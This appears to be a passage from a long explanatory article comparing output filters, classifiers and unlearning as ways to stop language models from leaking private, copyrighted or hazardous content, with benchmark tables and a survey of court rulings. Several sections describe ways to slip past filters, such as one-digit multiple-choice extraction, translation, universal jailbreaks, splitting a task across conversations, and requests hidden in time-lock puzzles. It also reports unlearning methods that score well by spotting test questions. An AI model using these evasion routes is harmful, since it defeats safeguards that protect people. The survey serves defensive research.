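WMDP's questions are multiple choice, so the model's whole answer may be "C". An output filter can't detect whether that letter gives away something dangerous, so Thaker and colleagues filtered the questions instead. They asked Llama 2 7B whether each question would suit a general college exam in biology or computer science. If the answer was no, the software prompted the main model to give a random wrong answer. An extra check exempted questions on unrelated subjects.

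The table gives the percentage of correct answers, except for MT-Bench, which rates conversation out of 10. Guessing would score 25%. MMLU is a broad set of exam questions, and RMU is the unlearning method that scrambles activations.

| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 57.1 | 7.10 |
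| Instruction | 48.7 | 39.8 | 39.0 | 46.1 | 6.81 |
| Input filter | 47.5 | 37.4 | 35.3 | 56.6 | 6.48 |
| Trained classifier | 31.7 | 39.8 | 34.8 | 54.1 | 6.45 |

RMU clearly beat the input filter on biology and cybersecurity. The filter did better on chemistry, where RMU did not change the score, presumably because its training did not cover chemistry. RMU also did more damage to related knowledge, cutting the score on ordinary virology questions from 52.4% to 25.9%, while the filter lowered it only to 48.2%.

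The classifier matched RMU on biology, but only after training on half of the benchmark's questions. When the researchers trained it on the scientific articles that WMDP supplies for unlearning, it did no better than chance on the questions, probably because articles and exam questions look different.

Multiple choice is also a problem outside benchmarks, because any user can put a question in that form. Someone who wants a private phone number could ask for it one digit at a time, with ten options for each digit, and an output filter would receive only single letters.

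### Do the weights matter if users see only outputs?

Thaker and colleagues base their case for filters on what users can access. If a developer has already published a model's weights, people keep their copies, and later unlearning can't remove the data from them. They conclude that unlearning is only meaningful for privacy when the developer keeps the weights private. Users then see only the model's outputs, through an API, so a filter and fine-tuning that produce the same outputs protect the data from those users equally well. Maini and colleagues disagree about instructions in the prompt, which they say do "not yield any real privacy".

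The API argument is sound, but it doesn't apply to developers who want to unlearn something before they first publish a model's weights, and a filter can't help them. A filter must also cover every way of accessing the model, and ChatGPT's name filter did not cover the API. Some APIs return token probabilities as well as text, and replacing the text doesn't necessarily hide those. The follow-up paper therefore recommends that researchers state what the API returns, how many queries it allows and whether users can still access older versions of the model.

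The argument also assumes "honest but curious" users, who may ask about the forgotten material but don't adjust their questions based on earlier answers or write prompts designed to defeat the filter.

Without that assumption, the name search is easy to evade, because a user can describe an author without naming them and ask for an answer that leaves the name out. The trained classifier can fail even with honest users. In *ICCU*, Pan and Wang (2026) retested it on reworded and translated TOFU questions. With 20 authors to forget, it blocked every original question and 92% of the paraphrases, but only 49% of the questions in French and 11% of those in Russian.

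A user who gets past a filter reaches the original model, with nothing removed. But paraphrase and translation also recover content from unlearned models, so both fixes work less well against users who try to get around them. Thaker and colleagues suggest combining the two fixes, for example by using a prompt instruction to hide the data until the developer can fine-tune the model.

### Taking down a copyrighted article

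TOFU requires the model to forget facts, but copyright doesn't protect facts. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoTaEval, a benchmark that tests whether a model can avoid reproducing an article while still answering questions about its contents.

They trained Llama 2 7B further on CNN articles, gave it the beginnings of 1,000 passages, and compared its continuations with the originals on eight similarity measures. A method's win rate is how often its output was less similar to the original than the output of another method picked at random. "Facts" is the score on questions about the blocked articles.

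| Method | Win rate (%) | MMLU | MT-Bench | Facts | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.6 | 35.3 | 4.7 | 40.5 | 1.00 |
| System prompt | 54.1 | 34.0 | 4.4 | 33.4 | 1.00 |
| MemFree | 24.8 | 35.3 | 4.7 | 36.2 | 0.94 |
| R-CAD | 41.7 | 35.3 | 4.7 | 40.5 | 0.53 |
| Gradient ascent | 30.3 | 27.9 | 3.3 | 26.9 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on the retain set | 64.1 | 15.8 | 1.5 | 16.9 | 1.00 |
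| Gradient ascent, staying close to the original predictions | 61.4 | 17.6 | 1.5 | 16.9 | 1.00 |
| Preference optimization (training to answer "I do not know") | 66.2 | 33.1 | 2.4 | 28.3 | 1.00 |

Three of the unlearning methods had the highest win rates, but two of them nearly ruined the model, and a model that writes nonsense doesn't copy anything. Preference optimization preserved most of the exam score but halved the conversation score and lost almost a third of the facts. Unlearning doesn't slow the model down afterwards, but it requires computation and a long search for workable settings beforehand.

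MemFree did little better than no protection because it tends to produce near-copies, which most of the eight measures detect. R-CAD reduced copying more but nearly halved the speed. Its score for facts was 40.5 if the software doesn't retrieve the blocked article when someone asks about it, but 5.7 if it always does.

The system prompt looks like the best compromise, which is surprising because a similar instruction failed in Zhang and colleagues' test of BloomScrub. However, Zhang and colleagues reported the single longest copy, whereas Wei and colleagues used a win rate, which averages over many passages. Wei and colleagues also found that some long copies still got through, even though they had picked the best of six prompts. They didn't test a filter that blocks the whole answer or rewrites the copied part, so their results don't show how unlearning compares with the filters that companies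 use.

In a second experiment, the article was in the prompt, as it would be if a chatbot had just found it on the web. Unlearning can't help with that, because the model can copy the text from the prompt without having memorized it. MemFree and the system prompt can still be used, but which did better depended on the model. On news articles, the system prompt had the higher win rate with Llama 2 7B (59.1%, against 45.7% for MemFree), while MemFree had the higher win rate with the 70B version (62.8% against 28.4%).

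### Why a low score can mislead

Thaker, Hu and colleagues looked at 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used separate sets of forget and retain questions. A method can do well on such a test by recognizing the forget questions and withholding the answers. Filters do this by design, but some unlearning methods do much the same thing.

Researchers put two TOFU questions into one prompt, one about an author to forget and one about an author to keep. A model retrained without the first author invented an answer to the first question and got the second right. A model trained to forget the first author with preference optimization refused to answer either question. ECO, which uses a classifier to spot forget questions and then corrupts the prompt, let both correct answers through. A filter that searches for the first author's name and replaces the whole response would have withheld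 both answers.

One test of RMU, WMDP's unlearning method, replaced one wrong option in harmless exam questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the forget set. The original model generally did slightly better with the change, but the RMU model's accuracy fell by 28%.

The test software happened to put a phrase such as "college biology" before the harmless questions but not the hazardous ones, and ECO's classifier relied on this difference to tell them apart. Without the added text, the classifier was right only 37% of the time, less often than random guessing would be.

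### Comparing with a model that never saw the text

TOFU's own main measure is harder to satisfy by withholding answers. For each question, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\text{average probability of five wrong answers}}{\text{probability of a reworded correct answer}}$$

with each probability adjusted for the answer's length. If the question asks which genre an author writes in, the correct answer might be historical fiction and a wrong one romance. They compute the ratio for every forget question, in both the unlearned model and one trained without the forget set. A statistical test then compares the two sets of ratios. If its p-value is above 0.05, the test can't tell the models apart.

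Thaker and colleagues concede that their output filters would fail this test. The filter that searches for names makes the ratio undefined, because it gives a correct answer containing a blocked name a probability of zero. They object that real users never have a retrained model to compare with. This is a fair defense of filters as protection against users, but it doesn't show that the model has forgotten anything.

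A pass is also weaker evidence when the forget set is small. A forget set of two authors has only 40 questions, so by the standard formula the two cumulative distributions can differ by up to about 30 percentage points and still pass. With ten authors, the limit is about 14 points.

*MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark of news articles and Harry Potter novels, adds a test for privacy. It measures how well a membership inference attack detects the forgotten text in an unlearned model, compared with a model retrained without it. If a hospital removes a patient's record from a model trained on people with one disease, even a sign that the record was once there could reveal the diagnosis. An unlearned model can give this away by assigning the text too high a probability, or one so low that someone must have altered the model. Only one of the eight methods tested avoided severe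 leakage.

MUSE's scores for copying and factual knowledge are easier to game because lower scores count as better. Yoon, Jun and No note that refusing everything pushes these scores toward zero, below a retrained model's. A fixed refusal can also leak information. If a chatbot refuses to discuss one private person but answers questions about others, users can guess that the person's name is on a list.

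### Filters have gained ground since 2024

In two comparisons from 2026, methods that do not change the model's weights mostly beat unlearning on these benchmarks, though in both cases the method's inventors ran the tests.

Pan and Wang's filter, ICCU, groups the forget examples by topic and has a language model write a plain rule for each group, such as one against giving instructions for making hazardous agents. When a question resembles one of the groups, a language model reads the relevant rules and decides whether to refuse. With Llama 3 8B, the filter lowered the WMDP scores to between 25% and 28%, about the level of guessing, and left the MMLU score unchanged at 60.6%. O³, the best of five unlearning methods, also lowered the WMDP scores to that level but cut the MMLU score to 49.8%, while RMU cut it to 26.4%.

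This comparison overstates the filter's lead. RMU lowered the MMLU score by only one point in the earlier table, but Pan and Wang made three unlearning requests in a row, and each adds to the damage. They also report that the filter's rules came from 1,273 biology examples, 1,987 cybersecurity examples and 408 chemistry examples. *TULIP* (2026) lists exactly the same numbers of test questions for WMDP, so the filter seems to have learned its rules from the questions it was tested on.

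Filters do seem to have improved, however. Thaker and colleagues' approach was to ask a language model whether a question is in the forbidden area. When Pan and Wang reran it using Qwen3-14B, it refused 47% of the biology questions and 28% of the harmless exam questions. ICCU refused 96% of the biology questions and 3% of the harmless ones. It also blocked about 95% of the TOFU questions in Russian, and two common jailbreaks made little difference.

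Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, tested a method between a filter and unlearning. Their software checks whether a question resembles a topic the model is meant to forget. If it does, the software turns the model's activations away from that topic while the model writes its answer, without changing the model's weights.

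They compared this with using the same check to add an instruction to refuse. On TOFU with two authors to forget, a one-billion-parameter Llama model with altered activations passed the comparison with a retrained model (p = 0.77), while the same model with the refusal instruction failed (p = 0.003). Both failed with ten authors. An instruction is a weak kind of filter, and Thaker and colleagues had already found that it didn't work on TOFU. But their stronger output filters would have failed this comparison too.

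Unlearning still does better than a filter in some cases. On an eight-billion-parameter model with ten authors to forget, two unlearning methods had combined scores for forgetting and general quality of 0.65 and 0.64, compared with 0.58 for the filter, although the method that scored 0.65 wrote much less fluent answers.

The activation method passed with two authors, so matching a retrained model's outputs doesn't prove that anything was removed from the weights. Turani and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who has the weights, or removes the stored topics, gets the original model back. Briefly retraining the model with the software switched off would show the difference.

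Their privacy results also show overcorrection. Before the fix, membership inference attacks identified the forgotten text almost perfectly. Afterwards, four of the five attacks scored about 0.25, where 0.5 is chance. An attacker who knows about the fix can reverse the guesses and score about 0.75. Jailbreak prompts reduced the share of forget questions that triggered the software from 86% to 74%, and the unmodified model answered the rest.

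## Does the answer change when the content is harmful rather than copied?

The answer changes because harmful text usually has no original to compare it with. A filter can recognize a page of *Harry Potter* by its sentences, but people can word an insult or a set of dangerous instructions in many different ways, so the filter has to classify text by its meaning. Cleaning the training data is harder too, because the developer has to decide which documents count as abusive or dangerous before deleting them.

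### Banning bad words

Early filters against toxic text used word lists, such as Copilot's list of slurs. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) tested one on GPT-2 in *RealToxicityPrompts*. The filter set the probability of every word on a public list of slurs and swearwords to zero. The researchers split 100,000 web sentences in half and had the model continue each first half 25 times. An automatic detector, Perspective API, scored the continuations from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted 0.5 or more as toxic.

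The table shows how often at least one continuation of a prompt was toxic.

| Method | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 48% | 88% |
| Word list | 43% | 81% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 23% | 59% |
| PPLM, which steers the activations with a classifier | 17% | 49% |

The model couldn't produce any word on the list, so the toxic text that remained must have used other words. If anything, the test overstated the list's effectiveness, because such detectors rely heavily on swearwords. PPLM also had an advantage, since it made only 10 attempts per prompt instead of 25 and so had fewer chances to produce toxic text. It took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2.

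Word lists also block harmless text. A list that includes the name of a minority will block some insults, but also text in which members of that minority describe themselves. Classifiers can have the same problem. Gehman and colleagues cite research in which toxicity detectors overrated the toxicity of sentences such as "I'm a gay man".

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found this bias in four methods that didn't use word lists. One trained the model further on non-toxic comments, and two others steered it during generation. The fourth, an output filter, generated ten continuations and returned the one a classifier rated least toxic.

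The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. PPLM multiplied it by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. The output filter doesn't affect perplexity, so they also had people rate the continuations. With all four methods, the model strayed from the topic more when the prompt was in African-American English.

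All four methods learned from the same labeled online comments. Raters unfamiliar with African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse mentions minorities, so the methods learned to associate both the dialect and mentions of minorities with toxicity. A developer can't avoid this problem by changing the weights instead of filtering the output, because the fault is in the labels.

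### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers learn from examples that a language model generates from a "constitution" of written rules (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with purifying restricted chemicals.

A model without refusal training writes requests and answers for each category. To add variety, the researchers translate and paraphrase this text and rewrite some of it in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add harmless requests to reduce false alarms. They then train two language models as classifiers, one to read the user's prompt and one to read the answer.

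The output classifier estimates, after every token, whether the complete answer will be harmful. Its training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{BCE}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_1,\dots,t_k)\big)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if not, and $p$ is the classifier's estimate after $k$ of the $T$ tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the right label. The first term keeps the classifier in practice at predicting text. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the answer. The user can therefore read the answer as it appears, which BloomScrub's rewriting doesn't allow.

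Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added. The classifiers increased computing cost by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers, but the sample was too small for this difference to be statistically significant.

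A fixed set of prompts doesn't capture how people can adapt their attacks. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people tried. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that worked across the questions. The contest was easier than a real attack in some ways, because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week.

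### Reading the question with the answer

The output classifier couldn't see the prompt, so a user could set up a code there and get an answer that looked innocent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes this weakness and another, in which attackers scattered a request through a longer text. Such disguises made the model less useful to the attacker. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%.

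The researchers therefore trained a classifier to read the answer together with the question. This made the system more expensive, so they added a cheap first check, a probe that reads the model's activations as it writes:

$$p_t = \sigma\left(w^\top h_t + b\right)$$

Here $h_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. The researchers estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion.

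If the probe's score stays high over several tokens, a small language model reads the exchange and gives its own score. The system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the small model. The table compares this system with earlier designs. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

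| System | Added computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

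The cost reduction is clear, but the improvement in security is less certain because the testers found so few jailbreaks. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 jailbreaks on average, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. Expert testers outside the main program found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

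Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computation and an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% comes from the small sample in the first study. The drop from the 0.073% in the table is about a third.

An average over all traffic is also a poor measure of how often the filter blocks people who work on the restricted subject. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers sent almost every biology question to an older, weaker model. *Access versus catastrophe* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules and cut these diversions by about 85%. The company could do this without changing Fable 5 itself, which is an advantage of filters. However, a filter protects only the traffic it runs on. For 11 months, Anthropic's classifiers did not cover its contractors' exchanges with its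 models, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026).

### Can a filter catch every harmful answer?

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that no filter can reliably judge meaning from a model's output. Their first argument is that no filter can recognize all malicious computer programs, because Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no procedure can determine for every possible program whether its behavior falls into a forbidden category. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, but antivirus companies have a similar problem in practice.

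Their second argument is about codes. If an answer is forbidden, an encrypted version is just as harmful to allow when the user can decrypt it. Now suppose that a filter permits some answers and forbids others. Some reversible code will turn a forbidden answer into a permitted one, and the user might know that code. A filter that must block everything that could be a forbidden answer in disguise is left with two choices:

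$$P = \varnothing \quad \text{or} \quad P = \Sigma^n$$

where $P$ is the set of permitted answers and $\Sigma^n$ is the set of all possible answers up to length $n$. It must block everything or nothing.

This proof requires a model that can apply any code accurately, which is more realistic when the model can run programs. It also sets an extremely strict standard, since even "good morning" could be a weapon recipe in some code. Finally, it assumes that the filter sees only the answer, but the user normally has to explain the code to the model, so a classifier that also reads the prompt might notice. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the proof doesn't cover such classifiers, though their other two arguments do.

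The third and most practical argument is that a user can split a harmful task into harmless parts and request each in a separate conversation. For example, ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but its individual functions can be ordinary. In principle, a user could extract any text with only two permitted answers, by having them stand for 0 and 1. A text of 1,000 characters at 8 bits each would take 8,000 conversations, one for each bit.

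To use this method, someone has to know which harmless parts to request and how to assemble them. That makes it less useful to beginners, the people Anthropic's classifiers are mainly meant to stop. Unlearning wouldn't solve the problem either, because the model needs those parts for legitimate work.

Glukhov and colleagues recommend ordinary security measures, such as restricting access and monitoring users. Anthropic now has a monitoring tool that might help, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude assesses each conversation after it responds. On Fable 5, this flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considers potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, a million conversations would produce 78 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. With so many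 false flags, the tool would be a poor basis for blocking answers, but it can narrow down what people and other software need to review. Someone still has to connect the pieces of information that a user collects in different conversations.

### When the filter is weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, ask whether a filter has enough computing time to recognize harm. Their main proof concerns input filters and uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. One such puzzle is to calculate

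$$x^{2^t} \bmod N$$

where $N$ is the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, but other people are believed to need $t$ squarings, one after another.

An attacker puts a harmful request inside such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the request, but a filter that runs much faster can't solve it or even tell the prompt from a harmless one.

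The proof shows that such a model can exist, but somebody would have to design it to look for puzzles and solve them. Ball and colleagues admit that this is contrived, but respond that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real, as when a thief stole more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum in 2016 through a flaw that people had considered theoretical. The researchers' other main assumption, that the filter is weaker than the model, is common in practice. For example, Anthropic guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a classifier built from the smaller Haiku 4.5.

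A second proof covers output filters, including some that run for longer than the model. It assumes that harm is hard to judge, as in a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. The paper acknowledges that an output filter is easy to build when it is easy to tell whether an answer is harmful. The proof therefore matters more for subtle manipulation than for explicit instructions that an expert would recognize at once.

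Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't guarantee safety. That seems right, but a developer can't learn from it how often a particular filter will fail. The proofs don't rule out methods that use the model's internals, such as Anthropic's probe, but they don't show that those methods are reliable either.

### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

A developer can also try to prevent the model from learning the dangerous material at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats.

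The researchers used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 biology papers, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of the terms. In the stricter version, they removed every match, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. In the other version, they used a small classifier to review the matches in the final stage of training and put back those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. A crude word list is more acceptable here than in a chatbot, because a false alarm removes one document from the training data instead of interrupting someone's work.

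The filtered models did no better than chance on biology questions adapted from WMDP when they had to rate each possible answer separately. On multiple-choice questions, where a model can compare the options, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but slightly higher than models with the best safeguards added after training. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' general knowledge.

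The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on up to 305 million tokens of relevant papers. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with existing safeguards. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those safeguards, circuit breaking, which scrambles activations much as RMU does. The same Wikipedia training did not restore the missing biology in the filtered models.

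Still, the attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and a determined attacker could run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to obtain than computing time. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create, and they cover only a relatively harmless substitute for the real information.

The protection failed when the information was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defenses withstood both fine-tuning and the abstracts. An output filter could cover such cases, but not in an open-weight model. O'Brien and colleagues add that someone who can find the right paper may not gain much from having a model read it.

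These were small models without chatbot training, and a much more capable one might work out some of the missing facts from general biology. The approach also seems to work better for knowledge than for behavior. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into producing toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, while a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or agree to a harmful request. The results so far fit this hypothesis.

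### OpenAI's goblins

A habit can also come from how a developer rewards a model during training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After GPT-5.1's release, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%. The habit was most common when users chose the Nerdy personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses had about 78 times as many mentions per response as other responses.

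During training, OpenAI used a reward signal to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, this signal scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than answers to the same tasks that didn't. The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused some of the model's outputs as training examples.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and employees noticed the same habit when they tested the model in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The company therefore added an instruction to Codex that the model should never mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant", according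 to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI explains why ChatGPT developed a goblin fixation*.

This was an instruction in the prompt, not an output filter. It relies on the model to comply, and no software checks the answer for goblins afterwards. Unlike a simple blocklist, it allows exceptions, such as for a programmer writing a fantasy game. OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a ban on every creature word would have blocked legitimate uses too. The company also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction.

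## Do courts and regulators accept an output filter as a fix?

Courts have taken filters seriously when the complaint is about what a chatbot writes. A filter is a much weaker answer to the claim that the model's weights are themselves an unlawful copy. Copyright owners control the making of copies, so a copy on a company's own computers can infringe even if no customer ever sees it. European privacy law likewise covers both storing and showing personal data.

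### Why Anthropic and Meta won in 2025

In June 2025, two judges in California ruled that training language models on books was fair use, a defense that allows some copying without permission. US courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. Users apparently could not get the authors' books out of the models, which helped the two companies being sued.

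In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California assumed that Anthropic's models had memorized the plaintiffs' books almost word for word. Judge William Alsup still ruled for Anthropic on training. He noted that separate software filtered users' inputs and the model's outputs, and that the plaintiffs did not claim any infringing text had reached users. He compared this to Google Books, which limits snippets so that people can't use the search tool to read whole books.

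The lack of copied output counted in Anthropic's favor more than once. When Alsup considered how much had been copied, he wrote that the amount made accessible to the public matters most. On the market effect, the authors had conceded that Claude did not give the public copies of their books, and Alsup said they would "have a different case" if it did.

*Bartz* strongly supports filters, but Alsup did not test one. He relied on the plaintiffs' allegations and the evidence before him. Later that summer, Ahmed and colleagues extracted nearly all of a Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though they needed a jailbreak. An author with that kind of evidence could bring the case that Alsup did not decide.

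The ruling also left open whether a company may copy books for a filter's reference collection. Alsup noted that neither side had raised the issue of any copies made for Anthropic's filtering software. In a footnote, he mentioned plagiarism checkers as a service that inherently needs to keep a library copy, and a filter's operator could make a similar argument. But he refused to excuse Anthropic's library of more than seven million pirated books, so building a filter from pirated copies would be risky. Anthropic later settled the piracy claims, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling on training.

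In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), decided by the same court, thirteen authors sued Meta over its open-weight Llama models. Meta had trained the models further to stop them from reproducing training text, instead of relying on a filter. Judge Vince Chhabria found that this appeared to have worked. Meta's expert could not get any model to produce more than 50 tokens from the authors' books, even with prompts designed to extract them. The authors' expert got 50 tokens in 60% of tests from the model most prone to copying. In the Google Books case, by comparison, an appeals court had accepted snippets that could add up to 16% of a book.

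Chhabria therefore rejected the argument that people would read Llama's output instead of the books. He based this on what the models produced, not on what remained in their weights. The difference matters because, in Liu and colleagues' experiment with Llama 3.1 405B, fine-tuning brought back much of the text that Meta's further training had hidden.

Chhabria also described a harm that no filter can prevent. Models can flood the market with new books that compete with the originals without copying their sentences. He expected this "market dilution" to defeat fair use in many future cases, but the plaintiffs in his case had offered almost no evidence of it. Alsup had dismissed the same argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well creates competition for authors. If Chhabria's view prevails, a developer could lose even if its filter blocks every copied sentence.

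### Can the model itself be an unlawful copy?

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London gave opposite answers. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced well-known German lyrics in response to simple prompts. The Munich court held that the outputs infringed copyright and that the model itself contained copies of the lyrics. It also ruled that Europe's exception for text and data mining, which allows copying for automated analysis, did not cover those copies. On this reasoning, OpenAI could filter every lyric from ChatGPT's output and still have unlawful copies in the model's weights. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that the decision is under appeal.

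In the London case, Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, and the High Court held that the model was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The court noted that the weights "do not directly store the pixel values" of the training images. Getty had also complained about the model's outputs, but it dropped that claim during the trial, partly because Stability had blocked the prompts in question. The court still had to rule on the weights, even though this filter had dealt with the outputs. In December 2025 the judge allowed Getty to appeal the ruling on the weights.

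The two rulings don't necessarily conflict. They concerned different kinds of model under different laws, and the courts had different evidence. GEMA could show lyrics that ChatGPT had output.

Lemley and Cooper report that US courts have not yet decided whether a model can be a copy. Several courts have rejected the broader claim that a model is automatically an adaptation of everything it was trained on. The US Copyright Office argued in a 2025 report that any work contained in the weights is a copy, because the weights are stored in a lasting form. But the Office also said in that report that effective limits on a model's output can help its developer argue fair use.

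### How a good filter could change the status of the weights

Lemley, a Stanford law professor, has represented defendants in several of these cases, including *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. He and Cooper expect US courts to treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort.

The statute doesn't settle the matter. It defines a copy as an object in which a work is "fixed", meaning stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce it for more than a moment. It also requires the author's permission for the fixing. Read literally, that requirement would rule out any infringing copy, so courts ignore it.

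Lemley and Cooper therefore compare models with older technology. A compressed photograph is a copy even though it has lost some detail, because the same file always produces the same picture. Microsoft Word, on the other hand, can produce any novel but doesn't contain one, because the user has to supply all the words. Where a model falls between these two depends on the book:

- Given any 50 tokens of the first Harry Potter book, Llama 3.1 70B has a chance of over 95% of producing the next 50. Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably call this a copy.
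- *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta. Many models won't produce any significant part of a book like this, even after thousands of attempts. Lemley and Cooper see no copy here in any meaningful legal sense.
- For other books, it may take hundreds or thousands of attempts to get a passage. Lemley and Cooper tentatively conclude that the model creates this text when it answers and doesn't contain a copy beforehand.

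The last group is the hardest to judge. Even a 0.1% chance of producing a long passage is strong evidence of memorization. For similar books published after training, Lemley and Cooper give chances between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-16}$. If the passage is the most probable continuation, someone who controls the software can use a search method that finds it every time. A work could therefore be memorized in the technical sense without being a copy in the legal sense, and whether it counts as a legal copy could change as extraction methods improve.

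Safeguards matter most at the next step, when a court that has found a copy in the weights could still call it *de minimis*, or too trivial to count. Courts have applied this idea to artworks that appear briefly in the background of a film, where viewers would hardly notice them. Lemley and Cooper suggest that it could also cover a copy that users can't practically extract from a chatbot.

They think that few users would make 1,000 attempts to extract something they can get elsewhere, and this gives a rough idea of how good the filter would have to be. If the model reproduces a passage with probability $p$, and the filter independently stops a fraction $q$ of the copies, the average number of attempts needed is

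$$\frac{1}{p\,(1-q)}$$

For a passage with $p = 0.95$, a filter that stops 90% of copies raises the average to only about 11 attempts. To raise the average to about 1,050, the filter would have to stop 99.9%. Real attempts aren't independent, because someone who finds a way around the filter can use it again and tell other people. A filter that blocks only exact matches would therefore be a poor basis for this defense.

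Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that memorization depends only on the weights, but under the *de minimis* argument, liability might depend mainly on what the model outputs. The same weights could then be lawful on a company's servers but unlawful once anyone can download them. Lemley and Cooper acknowledge that developers of open-weight models could face larger damages because every download would make another copy, though they see no good policy reason for this.

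No court has yet applied the *de minimis* rule this way, and Lemley and Cooper cite a study finding that the argument usually fails. Courts have generally held that a copy can infringe even if nobody uses it. But one appeals court wrote that a company is unlikely to infringe by "merely storing material that no one could access". A developer could also argue that a copy that stays hidden in the weights is fair use, for much the same reasons it would give for training.

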